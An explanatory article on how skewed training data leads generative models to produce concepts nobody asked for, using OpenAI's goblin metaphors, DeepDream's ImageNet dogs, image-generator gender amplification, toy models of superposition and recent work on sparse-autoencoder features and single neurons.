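# How skewed training data puts unprompted concepts into the output of generative models

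## What it means for training data to intrude on a model's output

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media after training on a very large collection of examples. Sometimes its output contains a concept that nothing in the request calls for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a recent case in which the company's language models, starting with GPT-5.1, put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. In the best-known older case, Google's DeepDream program drew dogs into pictures of other things.

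Training can lead a model to produce a concept unprompted because the examples contain a lot of it, or because a later stage of training rewards it. A skew is a difference between how often something occurs in the training data and how often it occurs in the world or in the developers' intended use. A model's default is what it produces when the request leaves a choice open.

### How a model learns a distribution

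The training distribution is the mix of examples a model learns from, including how often each kind occurs. A language model learns this mix by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did. The model writes by drawing one token after another from the probabilities it computes.

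*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats language-model training as density estimation, in which the model's distribution p̂ should come close to the distribution p that supplied the text. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over examples x from p. Suppose 2% of the stories in a corpus feature a dragon, and a model only has to assign a probability q to a story featuring one. Its expected loss is −0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q), which is about 0.126 at q = 0.2%, 0.098 at q = 2% and 0.519 at q = 40%. The loss is lowest when q matches the corpus rate of 2%, and it rises as q moves away from that rate in either direction.

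Image generators work differently but are trained toward the same goal. A diffusion model, a common type, learns to turn random noise step by step into pictures like the ones it trained on. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) therefore treats it as expected that such a model will replicate a skew in its data.

Developers construct the training distribution, so it differs from both the web and the world, and some of its skew is deliberate. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because all its training data are public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, made a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of more than 9 trillion. They trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would score best on a set of tests. The resulting mix had far more science, mathematics and software text than the web pool.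 They skewed the mix further by using quality scores. One example curve in their report discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times.

### What each training stage adds

Learning from this large mix is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages that turn it into an assistant are called post-training.

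Supervised fine-tuning comes first. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as training the model on pairs of a prompt and a response, with the same next-token loss as before. The model still imitates its training data, but that data is now a much smaller collection of example answers.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled to show which answer a person or a model judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these judgements, then use its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

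In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or, for tasks such as mathematics, a fixed rule that checks the answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy used to develop Olmo 3, divides the work between a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that updates the model on them. Because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from example text, a verbal habit that already appears in them can become more frequent if it happens to raise their scores.

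These later stages use little data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose recipe follows Olmo 3's, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. But they come last, and data from late in training has a larger influence on behaviour, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They also change the training objective. Preference training and reinforcement learning have no term that keeps dragons in 2% of outputs because 2% of the corpus had dragons. Kalai and colleagues observe that researchers often find base models well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies, but that models may become less so after post-training. Mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few of many acceptable answers, also arises largely in these stages.

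### Reproduction, amplification and intrusion

People who complain that a model "reflects its training data" may mean any of several effects. The simplest is reproduction, where a concept appears in the output about as often as in the data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, tested for reproduction by training image generators that take no text prompt, some on celebrity faces and others on fashion photographs. They used the same classifier to compare how often each attribute appeared in real images and in 10,000 generated ones. The average gap was as low as 0.71 percentage points on faces and 0.98 on clothes for clear-cut attributes, but at least 3.25 and 4.73 points for attributes that come in degrees. Some of that larger gap may come from the measurement, because the classifier has to divide a continuum into two categories, and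 a slight shift in the images can then change many labels.

Amplification means that the concept appears more often in the output than in the training data, and it is easy to measure badly. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a public training set. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated images of engineers. Across all occupations, the generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split of men and women than the training images were.

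Much of this gap came from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of images of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, against 30% for male mechanics. Seshadri and colleagues used prompts without gender words. Among training images of engineers whose captions also had none, 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's output. When the researchers dropped captions with gender words and kept those closest in wording to the prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

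So the model mostly reproduced the part of its data that resembles the request. This corrects the first figure, but users write short prompts and will still see fewer female engineers than the training set contains. Amplification can also arise after training. *How I Met Your Bias* reports that the settings used to sample images from a finished diffusion model can change how strongly it amplifies a skew.

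A concept intrudes on a model's output when neither the request nor the task calls for it, regardless of how often it appears. Imagine a recipe generator that includes garlic in 30% of its recipes, the same rate as in its training data. The garlic still intrudes if some of it is in custard. A concept can also be heavily amplified without intruding, as in the lighthouse-keeper stories that several current models write. Any one of them is a good answer to a request for a story, and someone who read only one would notice nothing unusual. By contrast, a goblin in a reply from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can look out of place the first time it appears.

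### The difference from factual hallucination

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked a language model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Unprompted concepts need not involve any falsehood. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. Each 7 is a valid answer, so checking answers one at a time will not reveal the fault, which is in their distribution.

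Hallucinations can also have the opposite cause from defaults, which come from what is common in the training data or well rewarded. Kalai and colleagues show that base models hallucinate more about facts that are rare in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless classify both faults as miscalibration, because each can be assessed by comparing the distribution the model produces with the one it should match. They call the framework diagnostic and do not claim a single cause. They also discuss the objection that the faults need different remedies. Letting a model look up facts reduces hallucination, but it is hard to see how that would make a random number more random. There is a theoretical link between the faults, though. Kalai and colleagues cite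 proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range.

### The output-to-data ratio

The output-to-data ratio helps separate reproduction from amplification. It is a concept's frequency in a model's output divided by its frequency in a stated training corpus. In the earlier example, dragons appear in 2% of training stories. If 2% of generated stories also have a dragon, the ratio is 1 and the model is reproducing its data. At 40% the ratio is 20, and at 100% it is 50.

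Fifty is also the highest possible ratio for dragons, since at most every story can have one. A theme in half the training stories could never have a ratio above 2, even if it appeared in every story the model wrote, so ratios for common and rare concepts are hard to compare. The ratio also doesn't measure intrusion. The garlic in the custard is an intrusion, but its ratio is 1.

The word "stated" in the definition matters because the ratio depends on which data the output is compared with. Suppose 2% of all the fiction in the training data has dragons, fiction makes up 1% of the documents, and dragons appear nowhere else. Suppose also that 10% of the stories used in post-training have dragons. A model that puts dragons into 40% of its stories then has three correct ratios: 2,000 against all documents, 20 against all fiction, and 4 against post-training fiction.

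Real figures vary just as widely. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, counted words in 20,000 stories from four current models and found the name "Elias" 2,428 times per million words. The table compares that rate with the rate in each of their comparison corpora, and the last column gives the ratio of the two rates.

| Corpus | "Elias" per million words | Generated rate divided by corpus rate |
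| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text, non-fiction | 2.2 | about 1,100 |
| Web text, fiction | 4.0 | about 610 |
| Post-training data, non-fiction | 0.4 | about 6,100 |
| Post-training data, fiction | 52.7 | about 46 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | about 900 |

The web and post-training rows come from Olmo 3's data, but the stories come from Olmo and three commercial models whose data are not public, so the ratios are only indicative for those three. The novels are a sample of published fiction and are not known to be training data for any of the models. The name is still amplified on every row, though the size of the effect varies more than a hundredfold between rows. When the request is for a story, fiction is the fair comparison, for the same reason that Seshadri and colleagues had to match captions to prompts. Finding out which stage of training is responsible requires comparing the web and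 post-training figures.

### Overrepresented compared with what

The ratio compares a model with its training data, so it can't show whether the data already had too much of something. If women hold 15% of a country's engineering jobs and make up 25% of the engineers pictured in a training set, the set overrepresents them relative to actual employment but underrepresents them relative to an even split. Seshadri and colleagues measure distance from 50%, and note that comparing a model with its training data answers a different question from comparing it with real-world statistics.

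Zhang and colleagues define bias as the difference between an attribute's observed share and its share in an "ideal reference distribution". When they subtract the bias of the data from the bias of the output, the ideal cancels out. They can therefore measure how much the share changes between data and output without agreement on the right share, but judging that an attribute appears too often still requires that agreement.

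Sometimes the request determines the right proportions. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up a tenth of the time. In other cases, the right proportions depend on the intended use. For a search engine's model, *GIO* (2023), a method for selecting training data, recommends matching the data to a sample of the queries people actually send. Even "representative" has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts a miniature of the population, which keeps every group in proportion, with a sample that covers every group whatever its size. A rare group may be plentiful in the second kind of sample even though it is nearly absent from the miniature.

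When the output is about people, deciding which distribution is fair is partly a value judgement, and some designers decline to make it. *FairGen* (2025), a method for steering image generators, leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of scope because it may depend on the use. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users choose equal shares, regional statistics or a target of their own.

Applying a single target to every prompt can itself cause an intrusion. Brookings recounts that in early 2024, users showed that Google's Gemini was producing pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range.

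Agreeing on what a model's output should contain does not settle how to train the model to produce it. Biderman and colleagues ask what share of women the training data should contain if an image generator is to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Matching the data to those statistics is not enough, and they know of no training method that gives the desired result. The calculation is harder still for language models, because each stage of training may amplify, preserve or dampen the skew from the stage before.

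## DeepDream and the dogs of ImageNet

DeepDream is a simpler case than a language model, because the network behind it went through one stage of training on a public dataset. The network was a classifier, built to take in a photograph and give a probability for each of 1,000 labels, not to make pictures. In May 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, wrote a program that altered a photograph to bring out whatever the network's inner layers responded to. As Miller recounts in *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev first tried it on a picture of a cat. The altered cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches, and canine features all over its body. Other people then ran the program on their own pictures and got dogs too.

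### How 120 breeds entered the training data

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly image recognition contest using 1,000 of these categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose them. In the first year they drew categories at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, to test whether programs could tell apart things that look alike. This brought the number of breeds to 120, so about 30 must have been there already, and dogs went from roughly 3% of the categories to 12%.

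Dog breeds are hard for a classifier to tell apart. In *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues note that the basset hound and the bloodhound have similar faces but different colouring, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colouring but different faces. The 2012 contest also had a separate task, which ImageNet (2012) announced as "fine-grained classification on 120 dog sub-classes!" The art organisation Rhizome pointed to this task in an early public explanation of DeepDream's dogs. But the task used only about 200 training pictures per breed, and the breeds reached later networks through the main list of 1,000 categories, which stayed the same after 2012.

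The skew towards dogs came from the list of categories. The organisers gave dogs 120 of the 1,000 entries and then filled every entry about equally, so no single breed had an unusual number of pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues report 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 in each category. The average is therefore 1,281, and at most 62 categories can have had 1,000 images or fewer. Hawranke and Scherffig, in an essay on DeepDream's debt to older systems of classification, write that the Yorkshire terrier had the most images of any category, but it can have had only 1.5% more than the average. By the same totals, dogs made up between 10.7% and 12.2% of all the images.

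ImageNet's 2012 challenge had more categories of instruments than of dogs. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) counts 130 categories of canines, including wild species, and 358 under "instrument", a heading that must cover far more than musical ones. DeepDream still produced dogs rather than tools, so the number of pictures in a group can't be all that mattered. Hertzmann, in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, suggests that visual similarity within a group also matters. Birds all have eyes and beaks, but a saxophone and an umbrella look little alike. The roughly 150,000 pictures of 120 dog breeds repeat the same eyes, muzzles and fur, whereas pictures from the 358 instrument categories don't repeat any one shape nearly as often.

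### The algorithm

Google released the DeepDream code as a notebook, which Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* reproduces. The network it uses has layers of units. A unit's output, called its activation, is high where the picture contains the pattern the unit detects. Units in early layers respond to edges and textures, and units in later layers respond to parts of objects or whole objects.

Training changes the network to suit the pictures. DeepDream leaves the network alone and changes the picture, so as to increase

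J(x) = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²

where x is the picture and the aᵢ(x) are the activations in one chosen layer, over all units and all positions in the picture. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a layer. This determines how complex the added patterns will be. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, got strokes and simple ornament from lower layers, and animals and buildings from higher ones. The notebook's default is a layer near the middle of the network.
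2. Run the picture through the network as far as that layer and record the activations.
3. Compute the gradient g, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast J would rise if that value went up slightly. By the chain rule, g = Σᵢ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x. Each unit therefore pulls the picture toward its own pattern, with a force proportional to how active it already is.
4. Add 1.5 × g / mean(|g|) to the picture. Dividing by the mean keeps the pace steady: the average pixel value moves by 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, however large or small the gradient is. The program also shifts the picture by a random amount of up to 32 pixels before each step and shifts it back afterwards, which stops patterns from settling into one alignment with the network's internal grid.
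5. Take ten such steps, then enlarge the picture and repeat, at four sizes in all, each 1.4 times the one before. The smallest version is 36% as wide as the original. A unit takes in a patch of fixed size, which covers more of the scene when the picture is small, so large shapes form first and the later rounds add detail to them.

The notebook calls its objective the L2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of their summed squares. Maximising this norm instead of J would give the same pictures, because the two gradients point in the same direction and step 4 removes any difference in their size.

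### From a faint resemblance to a dog

Mordvintsev and colleagues explain the effect with a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. One step makes it look more like a bird, the bird detectors respond more strongly to the altered picture, and the next step makes a stronger change in the same direction. This happens because of the weighting in step 3. A unit with zero activation has no influence, so the loop can only build on patterns that are already faintly present, and the starting picture affects the result. In Google's examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared in leaves.

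A cloud looks slightly like many things, though, and the formula amplifies a pattern more when several units detect it. Suppose that a cloud contains equally faint traces of a muzzle and a teapot, that ten units respond to muzzles and one to teapots, and that each unit strengthens its pattern by 1% per step. The muzzle then grows by 10% per step and the teapot by 1%. After the default 40 steps, the muzzle is 45 times as strong as at the start, and the teapot 1.5 times. Real units overlap only partly and their activations do not grow so smoothly, but a network with many dog detectors will still tend to turn an ambiguous shape into a dog.

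The notebook also runs the program on its own output 100 times, enlarging the picture by 5% after each full run. The result soon stops depending on the original photograph, and random noise works equally well as a starting image. Some patterns come up more often than others, which the notebook describes as "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning end states that many different starting points lead to.

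J has no term for dogs. It increases with any strong activation, so the image shows whatever the network produces by default. The notebook also has a more constrained version, in which the user supplies a second picture, such as one of flowers, and the program increases only activations that match those the second picture produces. This changes the style of the result without changing the training data.

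### Networks trained on places and cars

An obvious check is to run the same program on a network trained on other pictures, and Google did so from the start. *Inceptionism* includes pictures grown from random noise with a network trained on Places, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset labelled by type of scene. These pictures are full of architecture. In *DeepDream* (2015), the post that released the code, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka invited readers to try it with other networks. Within weeks, according to Tyka's *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), people had compared the ImageNet network with one trained on Places and one trained on a dataset of cars. Hertzmann reproduces some of the results. The pictures from the Places and car networks contain structures, but not the dogs.

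The dogs therefore come from what the network learned, not from the algorithm. According to the notebook, the Places network produced many of the pictures in Google's original post, so some of the towers and pagodas there may not come from ImageNet at all.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found the same difference by examining units directly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, they compared two networks of identical design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. They showed paid workers the image regions that most strongly activated each unit and asked what the regions had in common. Of the 256 units in a late layer of the ImageNet network, 15 detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs. In the Places network, 15 units in the same layer detected buildings.

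The units also change when the training data change. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places. A unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls, and two other dog units to horses and cows. When they trained a Places network further on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. In each direction, slightly more than half the units kept their concept.

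### Many dogs, or many breeds?

Two explanations fit everything so far. Hertzmann gives the more familiar one: 12% of the pictures showed dogs, so the network learned dogs well. (Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the network behind their cloud pictures as "trained mostly on images of animals". That would be an overstatement for the contest data, where instruments, coverings, structures and food together account for about half the categories.)

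The other explanation is that dogs fill DeepDream's pictures because the labels required the network to learn an unusual number of dog detectors. Telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier takes many more features than telling a dog from a teapot. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) describes the mechanism for a network that sorts cats from dogs. With only those two labels, the network can reach a low training loss using the features that most dogs share, and training then does little to make it learn the rest. With a label for each breed, it has to learn the features that distinguish breeds to reduce the loss. Hawranke and Scherffig offer both explanations together, and both could be true, since the organisers added the pictures and the labels at the same time.

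The best evidence on the question comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used 8,220 scenes with every object labelled to study why units in the Places network detected some objects and not others. The number of units devoted to an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared and 0.84 with how useful it was for telling scenes apart, measured as the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. In a related test, the researchers removed objects from pictures of bedrooms for as long as the network still recognised a bedroom. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced pictures and the walls in only 28%, though nearly every room has walls.

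This evidence favours the labels, but only indirectly. Common objects are often useful ones too, so the two correlations overlap. The result also concerns beds and buildings in a network trained to recognise scenes, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for dogs in an ImageNet network.

Cars provide a second piece of evidence. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a 2018 study of pretraining, notes that the contest data have 12,455 pictures of cars but only 10 categories for them. Pretraining on ImageNet only marginally improved a network's accuracy at distinguishing 196 makes and models. The network had apparently not learned the finer differences from thousands of car pictures under a few broad labels. However, cars make up only 1% of the data, and the study did not measure the number of car detectors.

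Khosla and colleagues remark that a large proportion of their dog photographs, which come from ImageNet, also contain humans. Hertzmann notes that very few people appear in DeepDream pictures, and that the contest had only three categories for them. This is a further hint that labels matter more than the number of appearances. If the number of appearances were decisive, DeepDream pictures should contain more people. The label-based explanation predicts that the network would learn little about people from the dog photographs, because a person does not help to identify the breed. The evidence is an impression of the DeepDream pictures, though, not a count.

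Arms had no label but still appeared in Google's dumbbell images, which Mordvintsev and colleagues made with a different procedure. They started from random noise and changed it to raise the network's score for one label, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. According to The Conversation's *What the dog fish and camel bird can tell us*, the network cannot distinguish what usually accompanies a thing from what belongs to it.

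But an arm can raise the score for "dumbbell" without having its own label, as long as arms are more common in dumbbell pictures than in pictures from the other 999 categories. The arms are both frequent within the category and useful for recognising it, so both explanations predict that they will appear in the generated images. Google's explanation of where the arms came from was also a guess. The category has at most 1,300 training pictures, so someone could count the arms, but Google's post gives no count.

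### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In the contest data, the number of dog pictures and the number of dog labels vary together. An experiment to separate their effects would have to vary them one at a time, train networks of the same design, run DeepDream on each with the same settings and starting pictures, and count the dogs in the results with an independent detector.

| Training data | Prediction if the number of pictures matters | Prediction if the breed labels matter |
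| --- | --- | --- |
| About 150,000 dog pictures with 120 breed labels | Many dogs | Many dogs |
| The same pictures, all labelled "dog" | Many dogs | Fewer dogs |
| A tenth of the dog pictures, with 120 breed labels | Fewer dogs | Many dogs |

The test in the second row would be the more informative one because it changes no pixels. The network would still have some reason to learn dogs in detail, since it would have to separate them from other canines. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, a 2019 study using small images, found that fine labels stopped adding much accuracy once there were more than 15 broad categories. The contest would still have 881 categories after the merger, so dog detectors might decline by less than the table suggests.

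Researchers have trained the kind of network described in the second row, but to answer other questions. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reduced ImageNet to 11 broad classes, one of which covered 118 kinds of dog, and then tested whether the network could find other pictures from the same original category. Training on the 11 labels alone worked poorly, which fits the idea that broad labels leave fine features unlearned. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) varied both the number of images and the fineness of the labels, and measured how well the resulting networks did on other tasks. Neither study was designed to count dog detectors or dogs in DeepDream pictures, and apparently no published experiment has done so while varying the training pictures and labels separately. The label-based explanation has somewhat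 better support for now, but how much each factor contributed is unknown.

### Limits of the case

DeepDream pictures are evidence of what a classifier can detect, but they are poor evidence of how often any model would produce a given concept. One can draw 10,000 samples from a generator and count the dogs, but a classifier has no distribution of images to sample. The number of dogs in a DeepDream picture depends on the layer, the number and size of the steps, and the starting photograph, all of which the user picks. People also chose which results to share, and probably preferred the strange ones. For these reasons, an output-to-data ratio for DeepDream's dogs would have very little meaning.

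DeepDream is also designed to exaggerate, using a loop that strengthens weak responses. In ordinary use, the same network processes a photograph once and returns a list of probabilities. A cloud that DeepDream turns into a dog may have activated the dog units only slightly at first, so the finished picture does not show that the network would have labelled the cloud a dog.

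## How frequent concepts occupy a network's internal features

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to one recognisable concept. A language model has more concepts to represent than it has room for, and training favours the features that reduce the loss most. How often a concept occurs and how much each error on it adds to the loss should therefore determine how a network divides its capacity. These two quantities match the two explanations for DeepDream's dogs, many pictures and many breed labels. Errors on a common concept recur more often, so common concepts should end up with more and finer features than rare ones.

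### The cost of leaving a concept out

A network layer holds information as a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, is less tidy than giving each concept its own dimension. It causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the network also registers traces of others.

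Their toy network receives a list x of concept strengths, most of them zero. It compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is one concept's direction, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over concepts and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i, or how much an error on it matters. In a language model, a concept would be important if recognising it helped a lot in predicting the next token.

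Suppose a concept occurs with probability p and always has strength 1 when it does. If the network has no direction for the concept and always outputs zero, the squared error is 1 at each occurrence. If the loss weights that error by I, leaving the concept out adds p × I to the average loss.

Suppose a layer has one dimension and two concepts to store, dogs and teapots. Dogs appear in 10% of examples and teapots in 1%, independently of each other. Both have an importance of 1, and b is zero. Elhage and colleagues identify three natural ways to store two concepts in one dimension.

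| What the network stores | When it makes an error | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs only | A teapot is present | 0.01 |
| Teapots only | A dog is present | 0.10 |
| Both, in opposite directions | Both are present | 0.1 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.002 |

When the two concepts are stored in opposite directions, a dog makes h equal to 1 and a teapot makes it −1, and ReLU keeps each from being detected as the other. When both are present, they cancel and the network detects neither. This happens in only one example in a thousand, so sharing the dimension is the best choice. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which reproduces the toy model, identifies the ReLU step as essential because it suppresses small interference. Without it, storing more concepts than dimensions is never beneficial.

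If dogs were in 60% of examples, sharing would produce a loss of 0.012. It would then be better to drop teapots and give dogs the whole dimension, which produces a loss of 0.01. The same is true if dogs stay at 10% but errors on them count 20 times as much, which raises the loss from sharing to 0.021.

If we return to the original numbers and add samovars, in 0.1% of examples, they have to point the same way as either the dogs or the teapots. If they point the same way as the teapots and just as strongly, the network registers both whenever either appears, which adds about 0.011 to the loss. Leaving samovars out adds only 0.001 because they are so rare, so the network doesn't represent them.

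Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all concepts the same frequency and varied their importance, so the example extends their setting. They trained networks with two dimensions on five concepts and varied how often the concepts were absent. When concepts were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of examples, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks changed abruptly between dropping a concept, storing it in shared dimensions and giving it its own dimension.

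Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Real networks therefore have far more room than the toy model for features to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### How often a concept must occur to get a feature

Checking the prediction in a language model requires a way to find its features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They applied it to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time. The autoencoder approximates the layer's activity x as

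x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the total strength of the features in use. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They looked for features matching chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. For each concept, they gave Sonnet the name, took the five most active features and had the model describe what each responded to. A person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

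Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of inclusion when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which are features that became active at least once in a large sample of text. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly under one mention per 12 million tokens. The smallest dictionary's threshold was slightly under one per million. After the researchers adjusted for the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to inclusion were roughly the same for all three dictionaries.

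This is what capacity allocation predicts, but the capacity is the dictionary's rather than Sonnet's. Sonnet could list every London borough, whereas the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The dictionaries were also trained on a mix of text very similar to Sonnet's training data. A rare element may therefore lack a feature because it appeared too seldom in the dictionary's training data, whatever Sonnet had learned, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities. Other features may also jointly represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

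The same caution applies to feature splitting. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues studied only Sonnet, which did not change between these measurements, so the finer detail came from the larger dictionaries. A direct test would train several copies of a language model on text that mentions a concept at different rates, then compare how finely each copy represents it.

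### The dispute over single neurons

Work in 2026 has questioned whether researchers need a dictionary at all, or can instead read a network's own neurons, the individual units in its intermediate layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found neurons less promising. For 82% of the dictionary features they sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and the neurons they inspected typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

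Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the argument public in October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) On his account, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one concept and spread to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

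Cammarata also offers a different account of what happens when a network lacks capacity. He trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in large ones separate neurons covered specific cars. If he is right, a network with too little capacity merges related concepts rather than unrelated ones. Samovars would then come under a broad teapot neuron, rather than being lost or grouped with something unrelated like dogs, and the network would treat a samovar much as it treats the more common teapot. That seems a more likely source of defaults than arbitrary sharing, though Cammarata's figures do not test it.

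Two technical studies in November supported parts of the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some had unrelated roles. In an Anthropic post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

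Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept, and Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on how that is defined. Another objection is that understanding most neurons one at a time could still leave a great deal to explain about any single answer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of top models' inner workings below 0.01%.

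Studies now provide fairly strong evidence that many neurons have a describable function. But they count the functions of each neuron, so they do not settle how a concept's frequency affects the capacity devoted to it. That would require counting the neurons devoted to each concept and measuring how that number varies with the training data.

### Golden Gate Claude

Having a detailed feature for something is different from mentioning it unprompted. Templeton and colleagues similarly point out that a model can have features for lying without ever telling a lie. To test whether features affect output, they held individual ones at a chosen strength while Sonnet processed its input. This replaces fᵢ in the formula above with a fixed value c, which shifts the layer's activity by (c − fᵢ) along the direction dᵢ. The rest of the network then processes the altered activity.

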